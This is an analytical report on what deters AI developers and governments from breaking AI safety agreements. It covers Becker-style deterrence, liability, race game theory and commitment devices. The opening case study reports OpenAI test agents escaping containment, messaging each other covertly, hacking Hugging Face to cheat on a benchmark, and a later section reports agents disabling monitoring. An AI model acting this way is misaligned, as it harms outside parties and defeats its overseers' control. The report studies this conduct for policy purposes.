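# Enforcing AI safety agreements: what deters companies and governments from breaking them

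## What counts as breaking an AI safety agreement, and who can respond

AI safety agreements are rules that AI developers and governments have accepted for building, testing and releasing the most capable AI systems. Some are policies that companies publish about themselves, others are statutes, and a few are understandings between states. They mainly apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A developer that skips a safeguard can usually release sooner and spend less, and a government that allows this may end up with a stronger industry than its rivals. Because both have a constant incentive to break the rules, compliance depends a good deal on what happens to those who do.

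### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, left a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a long task by itself, running programs and using tools. No one at OpenAI directed the attack.

OpenAI had already published two documents that bear on such an event. The first, its *Preparedness Framework*, is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model with "Critical" capability, it promises safeguards during development as well. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards,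 but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit Californian and European law. It lists "loss of control" as a risk, defined to include a model evading its developer's controls.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs had already found ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet without permission. They found a way to reach the internet on 26 May, two days before the new document came out. An internal team saw some of this in late May. In early July the agents caused an outage, and the leaders who handled it did not understand its significance. Their staff closed the gaps they knew of, and cybersecurity tests resumed.

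Those tests measured how well models could exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Starting on 10 July, the agents, most of them running on an internal research model, broke into Hugging Face and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They were trying to cheat on the test, but the break-in did not improve their scores. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

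Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported no sign of tampering with the platform's public models and said the company had contacted law enforcement. Hugging Face could not identify whose model was behind the attack. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its investigators linked the alarm to the intrusion the next day, and OpenAI publicly identified itself as the model's developer on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

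Many parties then responded. OpenAI restricted access to the research model, delayed training runs for its most advanced systems and published a technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, published their own investigation. The Iowa Attorney General announced that a coalition of states was demanding transparency from the company, and the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) made a subpoena public. In September, a public-interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that it is responsible for its agents' conduct (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California sued in November. By then, 15 other states had told OpenAI to preserve its records, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, had an industry-wide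 investigation under way (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

### Regime, enforcer, sanction, verification, deterrence

A regime is a set of agreed rules together with the bodies and procedures meant to uphold them. The regime that applied to OpenAI in July 2026 was a patchwork that nobody had designed as a whole: the company's own frameworks, the internal group that reviews its safeguards, some new AI statutes, and much older laws on hacking and misleading the public.

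An enforcer is anyone who imposes a sanction, such as a fine or a trade ban, on a party that breaks a rule. Courts, regulators, states, investors, employees and voters can all be enforcers. Several of the parties that responded in this case were not enforcers in this sense. METR and Redwood could not fine OpenAI or stop its tests. Their work was closer to verification, which means checking whether a party is following the rules.

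Verification was the weak point here. Hugging Face could see the break-in and reconstruct much of it, but it learned who was responsible only because the violator identified itself. The official inquiries also depend on what OpenAI discloses. California says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate attacks. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state's complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times.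 Outsiders have no good way to settle this dispute because OpenAI holds nearly all the records.

Deterring an act means making the actor expect to lose more than it gains, which requires knowing who the actor is. With AI agents, this is less obvious than it sounds. In one of the logs that OpenAI published, an agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. The prospect of a lawsuit against OpenAI had no evident effect on the agents. It could influence OpenAI's managers, who did not choose the break-in but did decide how tightly to isolate the tests, how closely to watch them, and whether to restart after the July outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) interprets the company's technical report as showing that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. To deter accidents of this kind, a sanction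 has to penalize such carelessness before anything goes wrong.

### Breach, erosion and exit

Defection is breaking an agreed rule, openly or secretly, or leaving the agreement to escape it. Despite the damage in July, it is not clear that OpenAI defected. Its framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical threshold. OpenAI has linked a different model, Astra, to that threshold, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Astra as a separate development from the incident. If the July model fell short of Critical, then judging by the framework's thresholds alone, OpenAI could lose control of it without breaking its promise. The California suit therefore relies on general law. The state alleges a public nuisance and unfair business practices, including misleading assurances that OpenAI tested under strict controls and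 constant oversight. No court has ruled on any of this.

The clearest breaches are open ones, such as when a developer releases a model that its own framework rules out, or a government announces that it will ignore a limit it had accepted. These cases need little investigation, so enforcers only have to decide whether to act, and everyone can see if they don't.

A secret breach benefits the violator until someone discovers it, so the odds of detection matter as much as the size of the penalty. With AI, the developer may not know about the breach either. OpenAI's leaders went weeks without understanding what their agents were doing. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says the company reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A developer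 can therefore break a promise of constant oversight without anyone deciding to, and managers who don't know about the breach will honestly tell an inspector that the oversight is in place.

A party can also stay in an agreement but weaken a rule by changing what it means. A dispute from February 2026 shows how hard this is to identify. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law in how it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident in its compliance. Fortune later added that, according to OpenAI, the disputed passage in its safety report clarified ambiguous wording in the framework. That may be true, but a company that can decide what its own rule means after the fact will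 seldom need to break it, and outsiders will struggle to tell an honest clarification from a weakening of the rule.

Vague drafting makes this easier. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review of the 2025 version, found it clearly better than the previous one but still not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

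Lawful withdrawal means leaving an agreement in a way its rules allow. States leave treaties by giving notice. A company can leave its own promise by posting a new version or by writing an exit into the original. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, reserves a right to relax safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to an April 2025 press report, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). This makes the promise conditional on others doing the same. Such clauses are defensible, since few companies will agree to be the only careful one, but they allow a single reckless rival to release everybody else. Leaving counts as defection when the aim is to escape the rule, but an enforcer will struggle to prove that aim, and may have nothing to punish even if it can.

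### Three layers of rules

Who can respond to any of this depends on where the rule comes from.

| Layer | Whom it binds | Who can respond | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company promises, such as a safety framework | The company that made them | Employees, investors, customers, the press, campaigners; a state, if the promise misled the public | Not by themselves |
| Domestic law, such as SB 53 or the EU's AI Act | Companies that operate or sell in the territory | Regulators, attorneys general and courts; private parties where the law lets them sue | Yes |
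| Understandings between states | The governments that joined | Other governments; voters and legislatures at home | Treaties yes, political declarations no |

EU law comes from an agreement between states, but it sits in the middle row because it applies directly to companies and lets officials fine them. President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police", so it belongs in the top row despite its name. The bottom row has few entries so far. Axios reported that month that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on the most advanced AI, but a dialogue creates few obligations that either country could break.

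A voluntary commitment can become legally enforceable. SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they wrote for themselves, and consumer-protection law can hold a company to its public assurances about safety. This also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise less next time. Agreements between states are harder to enforce. A domestic court can order a company to change its testing, but there is normally no court with the power to make a government comply. Enforcement falls to other governments, each of which has its own reasons not to act.

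### Why powerful actors are hard to deter

Large developers can absorb a fine. California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 or so losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be about $400,000. Counting by the number of people misled, for example, could produce a far larger sum. Even so, penalties would be hard to scale to the money invested in the industry. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to just OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The state has also asked the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and to take profits from the alleged misconduct, remedies that don't become weaker as a company grows.

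The same figures show a second difficulty, that the enforcer may need the company. Budget projections attribute California's move from deficit to surplus partly to that funding, so an attorney general who drives the industry away would leave his own office or his colleagues with less money. California still sued, but this dependence may well affect which cases a state brings and what settlements it accepts. Companies can also try to shape the rules before they are adopted. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft SB 53, alleges that OpenAI asked the governor to remove the bill's requirements for companies that work with the federal government on AI evaluation, and that it used subpoenas to intimidate critics. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied the allegations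 and tied the subpoenas to the company's litigation with Elon Musk. Governments have even more influence over enforcement, because they often appoint the officials who would have to restrain them.

A company can also try to avoid enforcement by moving. California has leverage over OpenAI because the company is based there, but a company can in principle move its headquarters, staff or riskiest training runs somewhere more lenient. The threat of moving may be enough to make a regulator more lenient. Moving works less well against a law that applies based on where a product is sold, such as the EU's AI Act, because the company would have to give up its customers there to escape it. Similarly, a country can escape a treaty by withdrawing from it.

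Violations are hardest to deter when the lead they bring outlasts the punishment. Myrow notes that federal investigations of this sort can take years. Four months after the break-in, the state's case had only just begun, and OpenAI had meanwhile opened a new cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected customers. A company that gains users, revenue and research experience by cutting corners keeps most of them even if it loses in court, and a government that expects a decisive military or economic advantage may expect that nobody will be able to punish it afterwards. The strength of this reasoning depends on how long leads last. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the capabilities of its July agents soon. If that is right, breaking an agreement gains a head start of a few months. Delay would then be an immediate penalty, and OpenAI accepted some delay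 when it held back its own training runs.

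## When a threatened penalty deters: the calculation and its conditions

A company thinking of skipping a safeguard can compare what it would gain with what it would expect to lose. *Crime and Punishment* (1968), by the economist Gary Becker, bases a theory of law enforcement on this comparison. The theory assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Offenders may have the same motives as other people but stand to gain and lose different amounts. Becker meant the theory to cover every kind of violation, including tax evasion and traffic offences, so it extends naturally to companies.

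In Becker's formula, an offender gains Y, pays a penalty f with probability p, and otherwise pays nothing. The expected utility of the offence is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where U measures how much the offender values each outcome. For an actor who cares only about the average result, this comes to Y − pf. If G is what a violator gains over complying and S is everything it loses when an enforcer punishes it, the threat deters when

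pS ≥ G

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), the economist George Stigler calculates that a $1,000 fine that one offender in ten has to pay is, to a first approximation, a $100 deterrent.

The table covers an imaginary frontier developer with an annual turnover of $40 billion that would gain $1 billion by breaking a rule. One fine is $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows per violation. The other is 3% of turnover, the general ceiling for providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The rows with a delay assume that the company values a dollar a year from now at 90 cents today.

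| What the violator loses | Turnover needed to cover it | Lowest p that deters |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 13 minutes | None |
| $1.2 billion (3%), at once | 11 days | 0.83 |
| $1.2 billion, a year later | 11 days | 0.93 |
| $1.2 billion, two years later | 11 days | None |
| $1.2 billion and the $1 billion gain, at once | 20 days | 0.45 |

The $1 million fine doesn't deter the company even if it is certain to pay, unless a court counts a thousand violations. The 3% fine deters only if the company thinks the chance of paying it is at least five in six. Confiscating the gain as well nearly halves the required probability, which is a good reason for California to ask for OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct on top of civil penalties.

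Two years of delay are enough to stop the 3% fine from deterring, and investigations of large companies often take longer. Delay matters less if the regulator calculates the fine on turnover at the time of its decision, because a fast-growing company will by then owe more. There is little direct evidence on how much delay matters. The criminologist Daniel Nagin points out that researchers have neglected delay, partly because it is hard to measure. In *Deterrence*, he observes that it is always better to pay a fine later, whereas someone facing prison may reasonably want to get the sentence over with.

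### What punishing costs the enforcer

The probability p is the chance that someone catches the violator, an authority brings a case, a court finds against the violator, and the court imposes the sanction. Nagin describes the certainty of punishment as the product of the probabilities of these steps, so a low probability at any step lowers p. For p to reach 0.83, four equally reliable steps would each have to succeed more than 95% of the time. In the Hugging Face case, enforcement might have failed at detection if OpenAI had not come forward.

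Each step also costs the enforcer something. In Becker's model, a higher p requires more police, judges and lawyers. The punishment may be expensive too. A fine moves money from one party to another and costs society little beyond the work of collecting it, but a prison sentence harms the prisoner and the public has to pay for it. An order to shut down a widely used AI model would also harm people other than the offender, because customers who did nothing wrong would lose the service. A trade ban similarly hurts exporters in the country that imposes it.

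An enforcer will punish only if it expects to be better off for doing so, counting the later violations that the punishment would prevent. Potential violators can make the same estimate. Suppose a shutdown would cost a company $20 billion, but the company thinks the regulator would order one in only 2% of cases. The expected cost of the threatened shutdown is $400 million. A $1.2 billion fine that the regulator would impose in 90% of cases has an expected cost of $1.08 billion, so the smaller penalty deters more.

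Stigler adds that an enforcement agency needs incentives as well as a mandate. He complains that agencies justify their budgets by listing their activities. For 1966, the Federal Trade Commission could report inspecting 12,625 plants and settling 213 cases over the labelling of furs and textiles, but it had no good way to decide how much enforcement was worth doing. If a legislature judges an agency by its number of cases, the agency has a reason to prefer many easy cases to one difficult case against a frontier developer.

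### Rare but enormous penalties

Detecting violations costs much more than imposing fines. Becker shows that if offenders cared only about the average result, the cheapest policy would be to catch few violators and fine them very heavily. Halving p and doubling the fine would leave the expected penalty unchanged and save money on investigators. In the example above, a 1% chance of a $100 billion fine would deter as well as a certain fine of $1 billion.

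Imposing the most severe penalty for a minor offence leaves no harsher penalty to deter worse ones. In Stigler's example, a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take $5,000. Similarly, if any breach of a safety framework would bankrupt the developer, a company that had missed one required test would have little to lose by skipping the rest and a great deal to gain by hiding what it had done. Penalties therefore have to rise with the seriousness of the breach.

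Evidence from criminal justice also counts against this approach. Researchers have long found that crime responds more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. Durlauf and Nagin found very substantial evidence that certainty deters crime and little evidence that severity does. Nagin later narrowed the claim to the certainty of being caught, because nearly all the evidence concerns that step. Few studies have tested whether making prosecution or conviction more certain after someone is caught also deters crime.

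His review relies on five studies of imprisonment. In a randomised trial, researchers threatened people who had not paid court-ordered fines with imminent jail, and even a short term was a powerful incentive to pay. In California, offenders who faced 25 years or more for their next serious conviction had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group, though the cost of such long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. The other three studies found no convincing effect. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, did not visibly reduce those crimes, and young people in Florida did not become noticeably more law-abiding at 18, when adult penalties begin. In a national survey, young men who reached the age at which courts treat them as adults thought their chance of jail for car theft had risen by 5.2 percentage points, but they did not report committing fewer crimes.

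Studies of policing gave more consistent results. When terror alerts brought perhaps 50% more police to the centre of Washington, D.C., crime there fell. In a randomised experiment, doubling patrols at high-crime locations reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly by being present, which persuades people not to offend. He found only limited evidence that arresting people afterwards deters others.

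Becker had a different explanation for why certainty matters more than severity. In his model, someone who reacts more strongly to a 10% rise in the chance of punishment than to a 10% rise in the fine must like risk. Nagin suggests that being caught has consequences that don't depend on the sentence, such as the disapproval of friends and the loss of a job. An AI start-up whose investors expect most of their investments to fail may well accept a small risk of ruin, while an established AI company may fear the investigation more than the fine.

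This evidence applies only partly to AI because it concerns individuals and mostly street crime. When German forces arrested the whole Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. A company that secretly skips a safety test is more like a fraudster than a robber, so a visible inspector may deter it less than a patrol deters a robber. The findings on severity also come mainly from sentences that were already long. Nagin believes that each further increase in a sentence deters less than the one before. Fines for AI companies are still low, so raising one from $1 million to $1.2 billion could matter a great deal, even though adding five years to a 20-year sentence does not. The studies support spending more on catching violators, but they don't show that a trivial fine will work if it is certain.

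### Harm that exceeds what the violator owns

Raising a penalty above what the violator can pay also adds no deterrence. Lawyers call a party that can't pay in full judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. He also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build a plant it shouldn't and spend too little on making it safe.

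The form of liability affects whether a developer takes precautions. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets could cause $10 billion of harm, and that spending $15 million on isolating its tests would reduce the chance of this from 2% to 1%. The spending would prevent $100 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, where the developer pays for any accident it causes, it can lose only its $1 billion, so the precaution saves it just $10 million and it won't spend the money. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes proper care owes nothing, so it will spend the $15 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million (2% of $1 billion).

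Shavell proves this result in general, showing that under a negligence rule, injurers start to take proper care when their assets are still less than the harm they might cause. But his basic model assumes that courts know what proper care is and can tell whether the injurer took it. This is a strong assumption for frontier AI, because developers disagree about which safeguards work. The negligence rule also loses its advantage when a company has so few assets that escaping liability isn't worth the cost of care.

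Insurance does not solve the problem by itself. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise have borne, so many people in this position will rationally choose not to insure. Governments can make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) argues in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that both measures can improve decisions about risk but may also shut out parties with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. Compulsory insurance tends to make the insured more careful if insurers can observe their level of care, and less careful otherwise.

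A large AI developer could pay for the damage from a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and there might be no court left to order payment. Penalties based on the harm done therefore deter the worst outcomes least. An enforcer can partly avoid this problem by punishing developers for breaking a rule, such as one requiring a safeguard, whether or not anyone has been hurt, because the penalty can then be small enough to collect.

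### When the penalty is the end of cooperation

Fines require an authority above the parties, which two governments normally lack. If one government breaks an agreement, the other's main recourse is to stop cooperating. Game theorists model this as a repeated game, in which the same two players choose again and again whether to keep an agreement.

Suppose each of two players earns 3 in every round in which both cooperate and 1 in every round in which both defect. A player who defects while the other still cooperates earns 5 in that round. Each player values the next round at 0.9 of the present one, and a single breach ends cooperation for good. Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 30. A defector gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 14 after the same discounting. Cooperation is worth more, so the players can maintain it without a court.

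The result depends on quick discovery. If the other player takes several rounds to notice, the defector earns 5 in each of them. With these payoffs, cheating becomes the better choice once it can stay hidden for seven rounds, because it is then worth almost 31.

Deterrence also depends on the victim's ability to retaliate, which a government with a decisive lead in AI might prevent. Let q be the probability that a defection puts the defector beyond punishment, a position worth 100 from the next round on. The defector receives 5 now, followed by either the 100, with probability q, or continued mutual defection worth 10, with probability 1 − q. With these later payoffs discounted by a factor of 0.9, the expected total is 14 + 81q. This exceeds the 30 from continued cooperation when q is greater than about 0.2, so a one-in-five chance of escaping punishment would be enough to make breaking the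 agreement worthwhile.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the payoffs of an AI race. The threshold depends heavily on the prize. If escaping punishment were worth 50 instead of 100, q would have to exceed 0.44. The example also assumes that the victim would carry out the threat, even though ending cooperation would cut its own earnings from 3 to 1 per round. Both sides would do better by resuming cooperation after a breach, and a defector who expects forgiveness has less to fear.

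### Models of an AI race

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning of people who want their country to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. In the paper's table, each of two actors gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The numbers only rank the outcomes. Each actor does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as is each round of the game above.

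The paper rejects this view, arguing that racing increases the risk of catastrophe for the winner as well as the loser and that it is doubtful the winner could dominate everyone else. If this is right, both q and the prize are smaller than advocates of racing believe. But a government that expects its rival to escape all future punishment, even if it is wrong, has an incentive to act before that happens, and the paper lists preventive war among the dangers.

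A model with explicit probabilities comes from Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, who study agreements that rely on AI chips able to report on or restrict their own use. Two powers have agreed to limit AI development, and if either detects a violation, both return to an unrestricted race. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth U, and both losing it and a catastrophe are worth 0. If c is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe and w is the chance that the first defector wins otherwise, the agreement is stable when

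U × (1 − c) × w < 1

The authors set U at 1.5 and c at 0.1. They base c partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. With these values, defecting is worthwhile only if the defector has at least a 74% chance of winning. They think fast detection should keep the chance well below that, because the other side can respond before the lead grows.

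This is much more reassuring than the threshold of 0.2 above, mainly because the prize is smaller. Winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation here, but more than three times as much in the repeated game. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation (U = 2), the threshold falls to 56%. The model also treats conquest by a rival as no better than extinction, which makes defection look worse than it probably would to a real government, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. Their general rule that cooperation is stable regardless of w if c exceeds 1/U is wrong, because their own inequality gives 1 − 1/U. For a prize worth ten times as much as cooperation, the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed 90%, not 10%.

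If a race is dangerous enough, each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. This changes the game from a prisoner's dilemma to what game theorists call a stag hunt. Punishment is then less necessary, because the parties mainly need assurance that the other side is complying. Verification therefore matters more than the size of the sanction.

### Penalties that keep parties out

A heavier penalty discourages cheating, but it can also make membership less attractive to those who intend to comply, because they might be penalized anyway. Enforcers make mistakes, rules are ambiguous, and a careful developer can lose control of a system by accident. Stigler notes that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it narrows the difference between what the guilty and the innocent can expect.

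Let e be the probability that an enforcer punishes a member that has complied. Cheating then raises the expected penalty by only (p − e)S, which has to match the gain G. A compliant member still expects to lose eS, so it will join only if membership is worth more than that.

If the company that would gain $1 billion from a breach values membership at $200 million after the cost of complying, whether it joins depends on p, the chance that a cheater is punished, and e, the chance that a compliant member is punished by mistake. With e at 5% and p at 50%, the penalty must be about $2.2 billion to deter cheating. A compliant member then expects to lose about $111 million to mistaken punishment, so the company still joins. If p is only 25%, the penalty must be $5 billion and the expected loss is $250 million, so the company stays out even though it never meant to cheat. Better detection allows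 a smaller penalty and keeps the company in. More suspicion does not have this effect, because it raises e along with p.

The trade-off is sharpest where joining is voluntary. A company can decline to make a promise, and a government can decline to sign a treaty. A law in a company's home state applies whether or not the company agrees to it, though the company can threaten to leave. The strongest parties have the most reason to stay out. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a power that gave itself an 80% chance of winning the race would refuse to join at the values above, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it and cooperation only 1. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, because racing would then be worth only 0.96. The weaker side could also offer concessions that make cooperation worth more to the leader.

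### A checklist

A threatened penalty is likely to deter when five conditions hold. The events of July 2026 met few of them.

- **A clear rule.** Managers and enforcers should be able to tell beforehand what would break it. It is still unclear whether OpenAI broke its own framework in July.
- **Likely detection.** The chance of catching a violator, and of every later step succeeding, has to be at least G divided by S. Outsiders could not identify OpenAI in July without its help.
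- **A large enough and prompt cost.** The penalty has to exceed the gain after discounting for delay, and the violator has to be able to pay it. The civil penalties that California seeks may turn out to be small for OpenAI, and may come years later.
- **An enforcer willing to act.** Punishing must be worth its cost to whoever does it. California met this condition when it sued.
- **A benefit from complying.** Members that follow the rules should do better inside the regime than outside it. A developer that halted its tests after an outage like the one in early July would lose time to its rivals, and neither OpenAI's frameworks nor the lawsuits that followed offer anything to make up for that.

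## Pre-commitments: how actors bind themselves in advance

An AI developer or a government can arrange in advance to lose something if it later breaks an agreement, or to be unable to break it. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains why anyone would want to do this. In one example, a man who wants to buy a house makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Suppose the house is worth $20,000 to him. Before the bet, he would have paid $17,000. Now that price would cost him $22,000 in all, so he would refuse, and a seller who knows this can take $16,000 or look for another buyer.

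The bet helps the buyer only because the seller can see it and the buyer can't cancel it. A developer that wants to reassure its rivals likewise needs a commitment that they can see and it can't cancel. If a company needed an outsider's approval to release a model, its rivals would have less reason to fear a rushed release and less reason to rush themselves. But they would be foolish to rely on that requirement if the company could quietly drop it.

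In his 1997 article *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a promise or threat believable. A leader ties his hands by doing something that will hurt him only if he later backs down, such as promising on television to defend an ally. He sinks costs by spending money up front that he can't recover whatever he does next, for example by moving troops to a border. Sunk costs show that he cares, because a leader who didn't care would not have spent the money, but they don't make backing down any worse for him. An AI developer that spends $500 million on protecting its models sinks a cost, while one that would forfeit $500 million if it released an unprotected model ties its hands.

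### Governments and their audiences

Few courts have enough authority over governments to hold such a forfeit, but governments do answer to voters. Fearon argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that leaders suffer politically at home when they escalate a crisis in public and then back down. This penalty, known as an audience cost, makes it harder for them to back down. Fearon thought it was larger for democratic leaders than for authoritarian ones, so other states should find democratic threats easier to believe.

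In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz tested whether the public disapproves of leaders who make threats and then back down. He asked Americans to judge a president's response to a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that he had threatened to push the invaders back by force and then did nothing. The invasion went unopposed in both versions, but disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. It rose further when the president had escalated more before backing down.

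Evidence of audience costs in real crises is weaker. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser built a dataset of military threats and found no relationship between a country's type of government and the success of its threats. Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen crises between great powers and found no evidence of audience costs. *The Cost of Empty Threats*, a 2011 paper by Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, argues that this is because leaders rarely make clear threats and the public cares more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches an earlier speech. A leader who never names the date, the trigger or the response can't easily be caught backing down. Leaders can also reduce the backlash by justifying their decision to back down. In a 2019 experiment by Miles Evers and colleagues, Americans punished both Donald Trump and Barack Obama for empty threats, but a president who said backing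 down served the national interest lost less support.

Both problems are serious for AI agreements. A president who broke a promise that no American company would train a model above a stated size before a stated date would be easy to catch, but a breach of a promise to develop AI responsibly would almost never be visible. A leader who abandons a clear limit can say that a rival country was about to pull ahead, an appeal to the national interest that voters can't check.

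Audiences also hold leaders only to commitments that the audiences themselves support. Jessica Chen Weiss has shown that the Chinese government sometimes permits nationalist protests because they make it harder to back down, so audience costs aren't confined to democracies. But those protesters want their government to stand firm against foreigners. Audience costs would enforce a limit on AI only if voters punished a leader for developing AI beyond it, but the research so far concerns leaders who failed to fight.

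### Five devices for companies, from weakest to strongest

A company can bind itself in more ways than a government can, because courts, trustees and banks can enforce its commitments. The table ranks five of these methods by how hard they are to undo.

| Device | Who can undo it | What undoing it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Managers, simply by not acting on it | Embarrassment, if anyone notices |
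| Safety framework | The company, by publishing a new version | Criticism from people who compare the versions |
| Board or trust with a veto | Whoever holds the veto, or can replace those who do | A conflict at the top of the company |
| Contract | Both parties together | Damages or a court order, if the other party objects |
| Posted bond | Nobody until the agreed date | The deposit |

These devices don't always rank in this order of strength. A trust whose trustees refuse to yield binds a company more tightly than a contract with a customer who will waive any breach. Laws can also strengthen the weaker devices, as SB 53 does for safety frameworks and consumer-protection law may do for pledges.

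A posted bond is money a company hands to a neutral party in advance and loses if it breaks the rule. This removes any doubt about whether the company can pay. But someone still has to establish that the company broke the rule, so the odds of detection matter as much as they do for a fine.

Developers have relied mainly on pledges and frameworks, and the vetoes that exist are narrow. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that elects some of the company's directors. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, if Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because its rivals already pose similar risks, the trust and the board must approve the report explaining the decision.

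### What became of the 2023 pledges

In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

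To get these figures, Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 indicators drawn from their wording. For example, one indicator is whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and another is whether it has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. For each indicator, a company scored 1 if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

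The 16 companies averaged only 17% on the three indicators for securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven companies scored zero, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points.

These zeros don't prove that anyone broke a promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. Some signatories mostly don't develop models, so the commitment hardly applied to them. A high score doesn't prove that the pledge worked either, because the company might have done the same things without it. The study does show that the White House created no way to check whether companies kept their promises. Nearly a year and a half after the first companies signed, a careful search of hundreds of documents could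 not establish whether a company had broken a pledge or had kept it without documenting it. Companies that expected this had little to fear from breaking a pledge.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, in September 2023. Anthropic said the original version "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safeguards fell behind its models, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. It activated the third level in May 2025 and left the higher ones largely undefined.

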